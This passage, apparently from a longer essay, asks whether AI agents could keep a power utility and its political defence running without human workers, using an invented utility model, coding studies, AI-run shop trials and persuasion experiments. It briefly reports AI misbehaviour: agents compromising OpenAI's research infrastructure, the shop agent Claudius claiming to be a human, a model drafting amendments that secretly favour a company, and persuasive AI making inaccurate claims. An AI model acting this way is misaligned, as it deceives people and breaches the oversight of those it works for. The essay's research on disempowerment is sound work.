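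Workers can resist more forcefully by striking or resigning. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) include strikes and people's choice of which industries to work in among the ways that people steer an economy. They expect AI labour to weaken both, since a socially harmful industry could easily hire competent AI workers, and a union has less leverage when the employer has an alternative. They make the same point about governments, whose soldiers and police can question or refuse an order. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that as AI replaces officials, nobody will remain to refuse an unlawful order or deliberately carry it out slowly.

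Staff can also expose a secret project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the people who would have to help a country hide a large computing centre from inspectors, including researchers, officials, builders, maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and employees in finance, procurement and legal departments. Any of them might report it. A project that used AI agents for the research and paperwork would have fewer people to keep quiet.

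Staff can also restrain a system without confrontation, by retiring or changing their minds. A retiring engineer takes her habits with her and makes room for someone with different training. Hughes thought that "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion" could alter even a system with high momentum, and conversion happens to people inside the system as well as to its critics. AI agents do not retire, and somebody would have to deliberately replace or retrain them to get the same effect.

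This brake is easy to overestimate. Few of the people who could halt a system ever try, and the directors and engineers at Leuna went on making petrol for a government preparing for war. Developers could also build some of the same restraint into AI agents. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) cites Coman and Muñoz-Avila's concept of a "rebel agent", which may refuse a goal that conflicts with its own motivation. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends rules under which AI systems obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. But someone has to write such rules in advance and choose which orders the agents will refuse, whereas an engineer can object to something nobody foresaw. *Whistleblowing and the machine* also records a concern that a digitalised workplace could remove the ability to disobey from everyone in it, including the remaining human staff.

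Replacing a utility's engineers with agents would therefore remove some people who lobby for new power stations and some who might refuse to build them. If premise 3 is true, the agents take over the lobbying and the refusals disappear. If it is false, both the lobbying and the refusals disappear, and the utility's course depends on whoever instructs the agents.

### An electric utility in numbers

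The following utility is an invented example, and so are all its numbers. Divide its upkeep into functions, and call any one of them *i*. Function *i* wears down at a rate *w_i*, which here means the number of jobs that come up each week, such as a broken line, a loan that falls due or a permit that expires. People complete *h_i* of these jobs each week and AI agents complete *a_i*. The system persists only if

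*h_i* + *a_i* ≥ *w_i* for every *i*,

and it survives the withdrawal of everyone who works in it only if

*a_i* ≥ *w_i* for every *i*.

The condition applies to each function separately because a surplus in one, such as billing, cannot make up for a shortage in another, such as repairing fallen lines.

| Function | Jobs per week (*w*) | Done by people (*h*) | Done by AI agents (*a*) | If the people withdraw |
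|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control room and planning | 300 | 0 | 300 | Continues |
| Billing and finance | 250 | 0 | 250 | Continues |
| Buying fuel and parts | 200 | 0 | 200 | Continues |
| Regulators and lobbying | 200 | 0 | 200 | Continues |
| Line and transformer repair | 50 | 50 | 0 | Falls behind by 50 jobs a week |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | |

The agents do 950 of the 1,000 jobs, or 95 per cent, but a strike by the repair crews could stop the whole utility rather than just cut its output by a twentieth. If the crews stop work, 50 repairs a week go undone. If the network fails once 400 repairs are outstanding, it fails after eight weeks, and the agents in the other four departments can do nothing about it.

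If the agents instead did 95 per cent of the work in every function, a withdrawal would leave only 2.5 repairs undone each week, and the backlog would take 160 weeks to reach 400. The utility would still eventually fail the withdrawal test, but its owners would have about three years to recruit new crews or automate the remaining work, provided the backlogs in the other functions stayed manageable for that long.

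*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies a similar arrangement. It builds on the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which the value of a product depends on the qualities of its tasks multiplied together. If four tasks each have a quality of 1 and a fifth has a quality of 0.5, the product is worth half of what it could be. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of exposure to automation overstate how many people machines will displace, because these indices add up the risk to each task, while displacement depends on the structure of the bottlenecks.

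They also find that partial automation can raise workers' income, since it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. Gans explains part of the reason in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group. For instance, a radiologist who no longer has to do routine triage can spend more time on difficult diagnoses. By the same logic, the repair crews might be better paid. They would then have a larger stake in the utility and more to lose by using their veto.

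Researchers disagree about how long the veto would last. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines become more productive as data accumulates. When tasks are gross complements, meaning roughly that more of one is a poor substitute for less of another, the model economy automates completely in the limit. Capital goes disproportionately to the bottlenecks, which are the tasks with the least data. By contrast, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement even in the long run, because moving from partial to full automation costs disproportionately more. The first model gives no date for full automation, so the crews could keep their veto for decades under either model. However, the second paper's cost comparison leaves out the owner's fear of a strike. An owner who expected the crews to use their veto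 might pay for repair robots even if they cost more than the crews.

A veto also requires enough people in the function to withdraw, and automation can raise that number to a very large share of them. Suppose that some years earlier, while people still worked in the control room, people and agents together could handle 360 jobs a week although only 300 came up. The share of the people who could stop work without leaving any job undone is the spare capacity divided by the people's own capacity:

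*f* = (*h* + *a* − *w*) / *h*.

| Agents' share of capacity | People's capacity (*h*) | Agents' capacity (*a*) | Share of people who can stop without effect (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 360 | 0 | 17% |
| 67% | 120 | 240 | 50% |
| 80% | 72 | 288 | 83% |
| 83% | 60 | 300 | 100% |

Before the agents, a strike by a fifth of the control-room staff would have caused delays. Once agents supply two-thirds of the control room's capacity, half of the remaining staff can walk out and every job still gets done. At 83 per cent, all of the staff can. If the utility had been using its spare capacity to expand, a strike would halt the expansion first. The overall share of automation is therefore a poor guide to people's power, since the control-room staff lost theirs at 83 per cent, while the repair crews still had theirs when agents did 95 per cent of the utility's work.

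### What the inequalities leave out

In the example, *h* can simply drop to zero, but this happens only if people act together. Each repairer may prefer that the others strike while he keeps his wages, and the owner can offer a bonus to anyone who stays. Automation has mixed effects on a strike because it leaves fewer workers. Fifty workers can agree on a plan more easily than five thousand, but the owner can also buy off or replace fifty more easily.

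The inequalities do not include ownership either, so they are the same for a city-owned utility and one owned by a distant investment fund. A city council that owns the utility can change its course by a vote, without anyone withholding work. Repair crews who used their veto against that decision would be overruling the public.

The largest omission is that *a* depends on the agents' instructions. If the owner can switch the agents off, *a* falls to zero in every function at once. If the owner can give them new instructions, the same agents can build a different kind of grid or close the utility down in an orderly way. A utility with *a_i* ≥ *w_i* in every function would pass the withdrawal test because it would need no human labour, but its owner could still shut it down the same day.

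## How far AI agents do engineering and management work

AI agents in the invented utility did 950 jobs a week, and every job counted equally in the arithmetic. Real jobs differ in how much somebody else decides before the agent starts and checks afterwards. This matters for premise 2, that agents can fill the sustaining roles, because an agent may do most of the jobs in a role well and still be unable to fill it.

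### Tasks, roles and authority

A task is work that somebody has specified and will check, such as calculating the load on a new power line. A role is responsibility for a whole function over months or years. A planner, for example, has to notice which lines need the calculation, remember what she told the regulator in March, and correct her own mistakes. Authority is the power to spend money, hire and dismiss people, or set goals without anyone else's approval.

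Holding a role is harder than doing its tasks, partly because mistakes accumulate. Suppose an agent has a 98 per cent chance of getting through any week without a mistake that somebody else must repair. If the weeks are independent, its chance of getting through a year without one is 0.98^52, or about 35 per cent. A human planner makes mistakes too, but she catches some of them herself, and an agent would have to do the same to work without human help.

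An AI agent can have authority without the skill to use it well. An owner can give a budget to an agent that spends it badly, and can take the budget back. A company's decision to put an agent in charge is therefore weak evidence that the agent can do the job.

### What the share of AI-written code measures

Software companies record every change to their code, which makes engineering by agents easier to measure there than in most other industries. Anthropic says its Claude models write 80 per cent of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The figure is self-reported. Anthropic also says that human review of this code has become the bottleneck, which it calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

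That law describes what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose a team spends 40 per cent of its time writing code, and agents make that part ten times faster. The team as a whole becomes 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6, times faster. Even if the writing took no time at all, the gain could not exceed 1.7.

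He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured something similar from outside. They studied records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

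The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at April 2026 levels raised output by 46 per cent. About 12 per cent came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

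The size of the effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. Two stricter methods compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted. They give average gains of roughly 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He et al. think these methods count growth that AI caused as growth that would have happened over time anyway.

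By the end of the period, the company had labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored, but output per developer had only doubled, even counting growth that AI may not have caused. One would expect about a tenfold increase if agents had taken over 90 per cent of the developers' job. Somebody still had to decide what to build, explain it to the agent and judge the result.

AI tools also took over some of the reviewing. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while AI tools reviewed about 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. Human reviewers also commented less, and they approved about half of all pull requests without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this measure misses many defects.

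Automated review takes over a small part of the error correction that Hughes attributed to people, since it can flag a faulty change to the billing software. But the company's records don't show agents deciding whether customers need the new billing feature.

AI adoption raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the second figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. An established utility probably has a lot of old code, so it may benefit less. Monthly spending on Claude Code, one of the tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer grew about 1.7 times. The company had set no limit on this spending and was keen on AI, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

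### Well-defined research and open-ended research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that works on clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day.

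The same document shows how much of the research role people kept while the AI intern did tasks. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. People still set the research priorities, chose which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, which sharply reduced one kind of training. Fortune (2026) contrasts the intern with OpenAI's goal for March 2028, an AI researcher that could set its own research questions and work with less supervision.

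OpenAI's success rates come from an AI classifier that judged the outcomes, and the company left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Still, the intervention rate is the most useful number here, because it exposes a gap in the utility example. The table listed 300 control-room and planning jobs a week, all done by agents, and no people. If people had to step in on half of those jobs, they would be working in that function after all. Let *r_i* be the share of the agents' jobs in function *i* that would fail without such help. The condition for surviving everyone's withdrawal then becomes

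(1 − *r_i*) *a_i* ≥ *w_i* for every *i*.

With *r* = 0.5, the planning agents would complete only 150 of their 300 jobs once people left. OpenAI's figure isn't a direct estimate of *r*, because a researcher may step in to save time on a task that the agent would eventually have finished alone, and because the figure covers only tasks that succeeded.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that nobody had broken down into well-defined tasks. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central research questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had to write a paper answering each one. One question was about the structure and controllability of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data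 no longer resemble what a model learned from. The agent had $3,000 to spend on AI use, as well as computing time for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented computers that kept crashing because of a missing directory. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

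The agents made poor judgments about how to run their projects. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments, and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. An AI reviewer that each agent could consult kept rejecting the drafts, often for reasons that the human experts later gave too, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

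The researchers had to step in three times, to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft. Nearly all the failures recurred when one project was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so they are unlikely to come from a weakness specific to one model. Two papers are a small sample, though, and the reviewers had answered the same questions in their own way and knew that a machine had written the papers. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

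Most of a utility's engineering is more routine than writing a paper for a leading conference. An agent that can debug a crashing computer and follow a test plan could probably do much of a utility's software maintenance. Decisions that set a system's direction, such as whether to build another large station or rely on many small ones, are more like writing the rejected papers, because nobody can state in advance what a correct answer looks like.

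### The office shop and its AI manager

The management trials started in early 2025 with a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, put a Claude model nicknamed Claudius in charge of it. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

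The AI agent Claudius lost money running a shop, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job. When an employee offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius promised only to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. After an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. It also spent part of two days claiming to be a person who wore a blue blazer.

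Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including a stock system that showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made the quotes higher but more realistic. Anthropic said it had rediscovered why bureaucracy matters, since procedures give a business a memory that its employees can rely on. Hughes had counted bureaucracy among the characteristics of a system with momentum. In this case, people wrote the procedures after seeing what went wrong.

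An AI chief executive, nicknamed Seymour Cash, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but it approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects the business started to make money despite its chief executive. The two agents used the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Neither objected to a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price until an employee mentioned that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

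Layers of AI agents may not check each other as well as the human hierarchy they replace. A finance director is a useful check on a purchasing manager because she is likely to notice different things. If agents that are copies of one model do both jobs, the finance agent may approve the purchasing agent's mistakes, and a utility could have ten levels of approval that are only as reliable as one or two.

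*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the premise of the experiment as an agent running a business with no human input. In practice, people delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued the agents from awkward deals with customers. Even in the second phase, the agent Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so that it would always check a purchase with a person. It did many of a shopkeeper's tasks and filled part of the role, but had very little authority.

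### A shop with a lease and employees

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent, Luna, considerably more authority. The founders signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna set the prices and opening hours, chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that its only instruction was to make a profit.

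The shop run by the AI agent Luna has not made a profit. The German trade publication etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 of the budget was left after five months. Sales had brought in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for using its model. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relies on the New York Times, instead reports that the shop had lost $62,000, so one of the two articles may have confused the money left with the money lost.

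If the sales went into the same account, the larger remaining balance implies that the shop had spent about $60,000 in total. Five months' rent comes to $37,500 and the AI model cost $20,000, which would leave only $2,500 for all the stock and wages. Andon Labs was presumably paying some of the costs separately, in which case the true loss was greater than the account shows.

The loss is hard to interpret because nobody ran a similar shop nearby with a human manager, and plenty of new shops with human managers lose money in their first months. Some of Luna's decisions were plainly poor, such as charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. But the AI model cost about $4,000 a month, which is not obviously more than a human manager would have cost. Anthropic said of Claudius that an AI manager doesn't have to be perfect for businesses to adopt it, only competitive with people at a lower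 cost.

Luna's dealings with employees are more informative because they show whether it could keep track of a situation over months. Entrepreneur reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. It offered an employee an advance on her wages through a payment account it did not have, and posted another employee's salary where colleagues could see it. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told the New York Times that she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things.

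In August 2026 people at Andon Labs dismissed an employee after reviewing a recommendation from Luna, which headlines reported as Luna's first dismissal of an employee. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Stan explains that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its records for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal only after that. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, thought a human manager would probably have acted much sooner.

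The accounts conflict on what happened before that. In Stan's version, Luna had issued increasingly severe warnings and arranged extra training. etailment reports that the shop's employees arrived late 27 times without receiving a single warning. In both versions, the agent wrote a policy and answered messages but did not connect the two tasks until somebody told it to.

Luna also has less authority over the staff than it appears to. Although it could spend $100,000, it could not end anyone's employment on its own. Andon Labs is the legal employer, guarantees the wages and reads the messages. According to etailment, Andon Labs has had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law unless the employees themselves checked that it did.

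Petersson also mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more profit. Some of the shop's losses may therefore come from developers training models to be agreeable, which they could change, rather than from a lack of ability. The founders also had a reason to leave the weaknesses alone. They told Observer they wanted to find out what an agent could handle, while an ordinary owner would have added controls after the first unpaid bill.

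### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month. Baristas make the coffee, and an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, does almost everything else, from hiring to stock control. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money spent had gone on one-time setup costs.

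Mona's early orders showed little understanding of the kitchen. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also tried to deal with spoiling tomatoes by ordering 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

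In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, a barista described a manager much like Luna. Mona had hired him after a 30-minute interview and paid him well, but it also sent him messages at night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies out of his own pocket. Andon Labs approved of the wages Mona had set and said it would have stepped in if they had been low.

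In its early weeks the café drew 50 to 80 curious visitors a day, but by November 2026 the novelty had apparently worn off. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the cost of running the AI model matched or exceeded the takings. A café with ten customers a day would struggle under any manager. But a human owner who saw those figures might shorten the opening hours or close, whereas in these trials Andon Labs decides whether to keep paying, and the café survives because people outside it are interested in the experiment.

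### Which of a utility's roles agents could fill

No power company took part in these studies and trials, so extending their results from a software firm or a café to a utility is an inference. A utility has more money and more specialised staff than a café. It can also write detailed procedures for most routine work, and such procedures helped Claudius a good deal. But it has less room for error, since a wrong order for transformers costs far more than a wrong order for eggs and may take years to put right.

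| Work in a utility | Separate tasks | The role over months | Authority | Who produced the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Agents do most of the writing at some firms | People still choose the work and check much of it | With people | Anthropic and OpenAI on themselves; He and colleagues independently, from company records |
| Research and long-term planning | Well-defined ones, often with human help | Not shown; the original authors rejected both test papers | With people | OpenAI on itself; Kirgis and colleagues independently |
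| Buying, pricing and budgets | Yes, with expensive mistakes | Improved in the office shop; no profit in the San Francisco shop or the café | Luna had a budget and a card | Anthropic and Andon Labs on their own trials, partly through the press |
| Managing staff | Interviews, rotas and messages | Poor; Luna and Mona lost track of rules and requests | Shared; Andon Labs is Luna's legal safeguard | Andon Labs and its employees, through the press |

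The evidence therefore supports premise 2 well for many separate software engineering tasks, but doesn't support it for the role of planner or manager. The shops fall well short of the earlier test of months of work without supervision. Luna and Mona worked for months, but Andon Labs watched them and the staff reminded them of things.

The trials don't show that the gap will last. With newer models and better tools, Claudius went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year. The agents in the later shops also had harder jobs. Memory was a weakness in all of these businesses, but it may be easier to fix than judgment, because a company can force an agent to check its own policies before answering an employee.

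Even a modest improvement in agents would reduce the number of people a utility needs, but it would be less likely to eliminate the need for them. If only 2 per cent of the agents' 950 weekly jobs required a person to step in, two or three supervisors could handle the resulting 19 jobs. If those jobs were essential, the supervisors would have a veto like the repair crews', but three people are even easier to buy off or replace than fifty.

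## How far AI agents do lobbying and political defence

Even if agents run a utility well, a city council can vote to close it or a regulator can ban what it sells. Somebody has to defend the system against such decisions, and premise 2 is that agents can do this too.

Lobbying includes several kinds of work. Suppose a regulator's board is considering a rule against gas water heaters. A gas company's lobbyists monitor the agenda to hear about the rule in time, and they draft alternative wording. They mobilise customers and local businesses to object, and try to persuade anyone who is undecided. They gain access to board members, which may mean a meeting or just a returned phone call. They also make credible promises or threats, such as offering to cut emissions voluntarily or warning that the company will sue.

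### Monitoring bills and drafting text

In an early experiment on monitoring and drafting, *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) had OpenAI's language model text-davinci-003 judge whether bills in the US Congress were relevant to particular companies. The model gave an explanation and a confidence level for each judgment. If it judged a bill relevant, it drafted a letter asking the sponsor to change the bill.

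Nay checked the judgments against hundreds of known answers. Most of the bills were irrelevant to the company in question, so always answering "irrelevant" would usually have been right. The model did better than this low baseline, but its predecessor did worse. The benchmark did not measure whether the letters would have changed a sponsor's mind. In *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024), one model drafted amendments that secretly favoured a company while another tried to identify the beneficiary.

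Models have improved so much since then that these tests are mainly of historical interest. In Britain, a service called Objector.ai uses AI to identify and write formal objections to local planning applications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). Monitoring and drafting resemble the well-defined software tasks that agents do well. A client can specify which subjects to monitor, and a lawyer can check a draft before it goes out.

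### Fake comments without language models

Mobilising supporters is harder to judge, because lobbyists could fake public support on a huge scale before capable language models existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The commission received more than 22 million public comments. Nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to an Associated Press report on an investigation by the New York Attorney General (Arbel, 2021).

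The broadband industry paid for about half of the fake comments. Common Dreams (2021) quotes the investigation's finding that a $4.2 million campaign run through a non-profit called Broadband for America produced 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal. The non-profit's members included AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast, though the Attorney General did not directly name the companies that funded the campaign. According to Fierce Network, the group's lobbying firm hired three companies that collect consumers' details for marketing. These companies were supposed to recruit real people with gift cards and sweepstakes, but nearly all of the contractors made up the responses. The group wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

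Even if the whole budget went on fake comments, each one cost less than 50 cents. A language model could lower that price, but the price was hardly an obstacle. More importantly, a model can word every comment differently, so officials can no longer spot a campaign by looking for thousands of identical messages.

### The campaign against clean-air rules in Southern California

The best-known recent case concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 to reject rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas appliance, and heat pumps were to reach 30 per cent of heater sales by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500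 premature deaths. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing them, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

Public affairs consultant Matt Klink ran the comment campaign through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots advocacy. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. He did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign or how much it cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). His firm's connection to the gas company is suggestive but doesn't prove that it paid.

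Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the district's staff tried to check the comments by contacting 172 of the people named as senders. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a comment, and three knew nothing about it. The district rightly called this inconclusive, because fewer than 3 per cent replied and people who had not sent a comment may have been more likely to answer than those who had. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that people had forgotten.

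Staff also found that one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, and that several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the letters. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of the newspaper's original article, acknowledges that nobody outside the company knew how it had used AI. Clevinger later denied that AI had written the letters in this campaign, but said clients were using the tool in others. He would not explain how the company had produced the 20,000 comments. He had earlier told a trade magazine that the company had approached more than half a million people, or about 25 for every comment. Real supporters could have produced that many comments, so the case is weaker evidence of what AI can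 do than the headlines imply.

Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But the board was also under other pressure. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades* reported before the vote that a coalition including Southern California Gas had already weakened and delayed the rules. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed them. A federal prosecutor had also threatened legal action. If two members had switched sides, the vote would have gone the other way, and there is no way to tell which of these pressures, if any, decided their votes.

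A similar dispute followed around San Francisco, where the local air district was considering a rule to phase out gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for at least 85 letters through another platform that advertises AI tools. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written the letters sent in their names. The council denied using AI. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found that Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council would not say what the money was for. Takemura dates emails from the campaign to 2025, before that payment, so Chevron may not have paid for the letters. In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year.

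Both campaigns had the easier side because they were defending the existing system. Gas heaters stay on sale until reformers get a majority of the board to act, so defenders gain from doubt and delay. An agent could be a fairly poor lobbyist and still be useful for this kind of defence.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The evidence on persuasion is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online, who took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was an AI model or a human. They measured each persuader's effect against a control group who had chatted with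 an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions and had good reason to try hard. They chose the proposals and could win up to £1,000, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

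The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without the limits and 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion well across people and AI models, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

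The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could also persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered about the policy proposals, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

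### From changing minds to changing votes

Persuading thousands of strangers is different from persuading a board of thirteen. The participants had joined a paid study, and their policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A board member can ignore a message, knows many of the people who lobby her, and also hears from their opponents. She has little time, so an AI's ability to write 300 words in a second is less useful with her than with someone paid to read them.

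An average change in opinion is also a poor guide to votes, because a member who moves from 20 to 33 on a 100-point scale still votes no. But in the experiments, 48 per cent of initial opponents who talked to an AI ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders. A campaign that could do the same with voters might well win a close referendum.

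Legislators and regulators also care what the public thinks, so an AI can influence them indirectly. The fake net neutrality comments were meant to make it look as if millions of people wanted the repeal, so they did not need a convincing argument about internet policy. An AI that persuaded real people to write would be more useful to a client than one that forged letters, because real supporters will confirm their letters if an official calls. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI persuaded people to sign petitions, but their own experiments measured participants' opinions and donations, not the effect on officials' decisions.

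The fading matters less to a company that can campaign this week for a vote next week than to an electricity system that needs public consent for decades. The system's operators would have to keep persuading people. Agents could at least keep repeating the conversations, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition would maintain the effect.

### Access, promises and threats

In the weeks before the South Coast vote, the federal prosecutor Bill Essayli warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A language model could have written the same warning, but the board had reason to take Essayli's seriously because he could go to court.

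Companies can make credible threats too. A spokesman for the Bay Area Council told Green that California's governor and legislature had backed away from some regulations because those rules were driving refineries out of the state. A refinery's owner can credibly threaten to close it, or sign an enforceable contract to keep it open. An AI agent can't do either, because it owns no refinery and nobody can sue it for breaking a promise.

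The person behind a promise can, however, be a corporation, which is a legal person able to own property and make contracts. Its directors could authorise an agent to negotiate for it, and officials would then judge the agent's offer by whether the company could and would honour it. The directors could still overrule the agent, just as they can overrule a human lobbyist.

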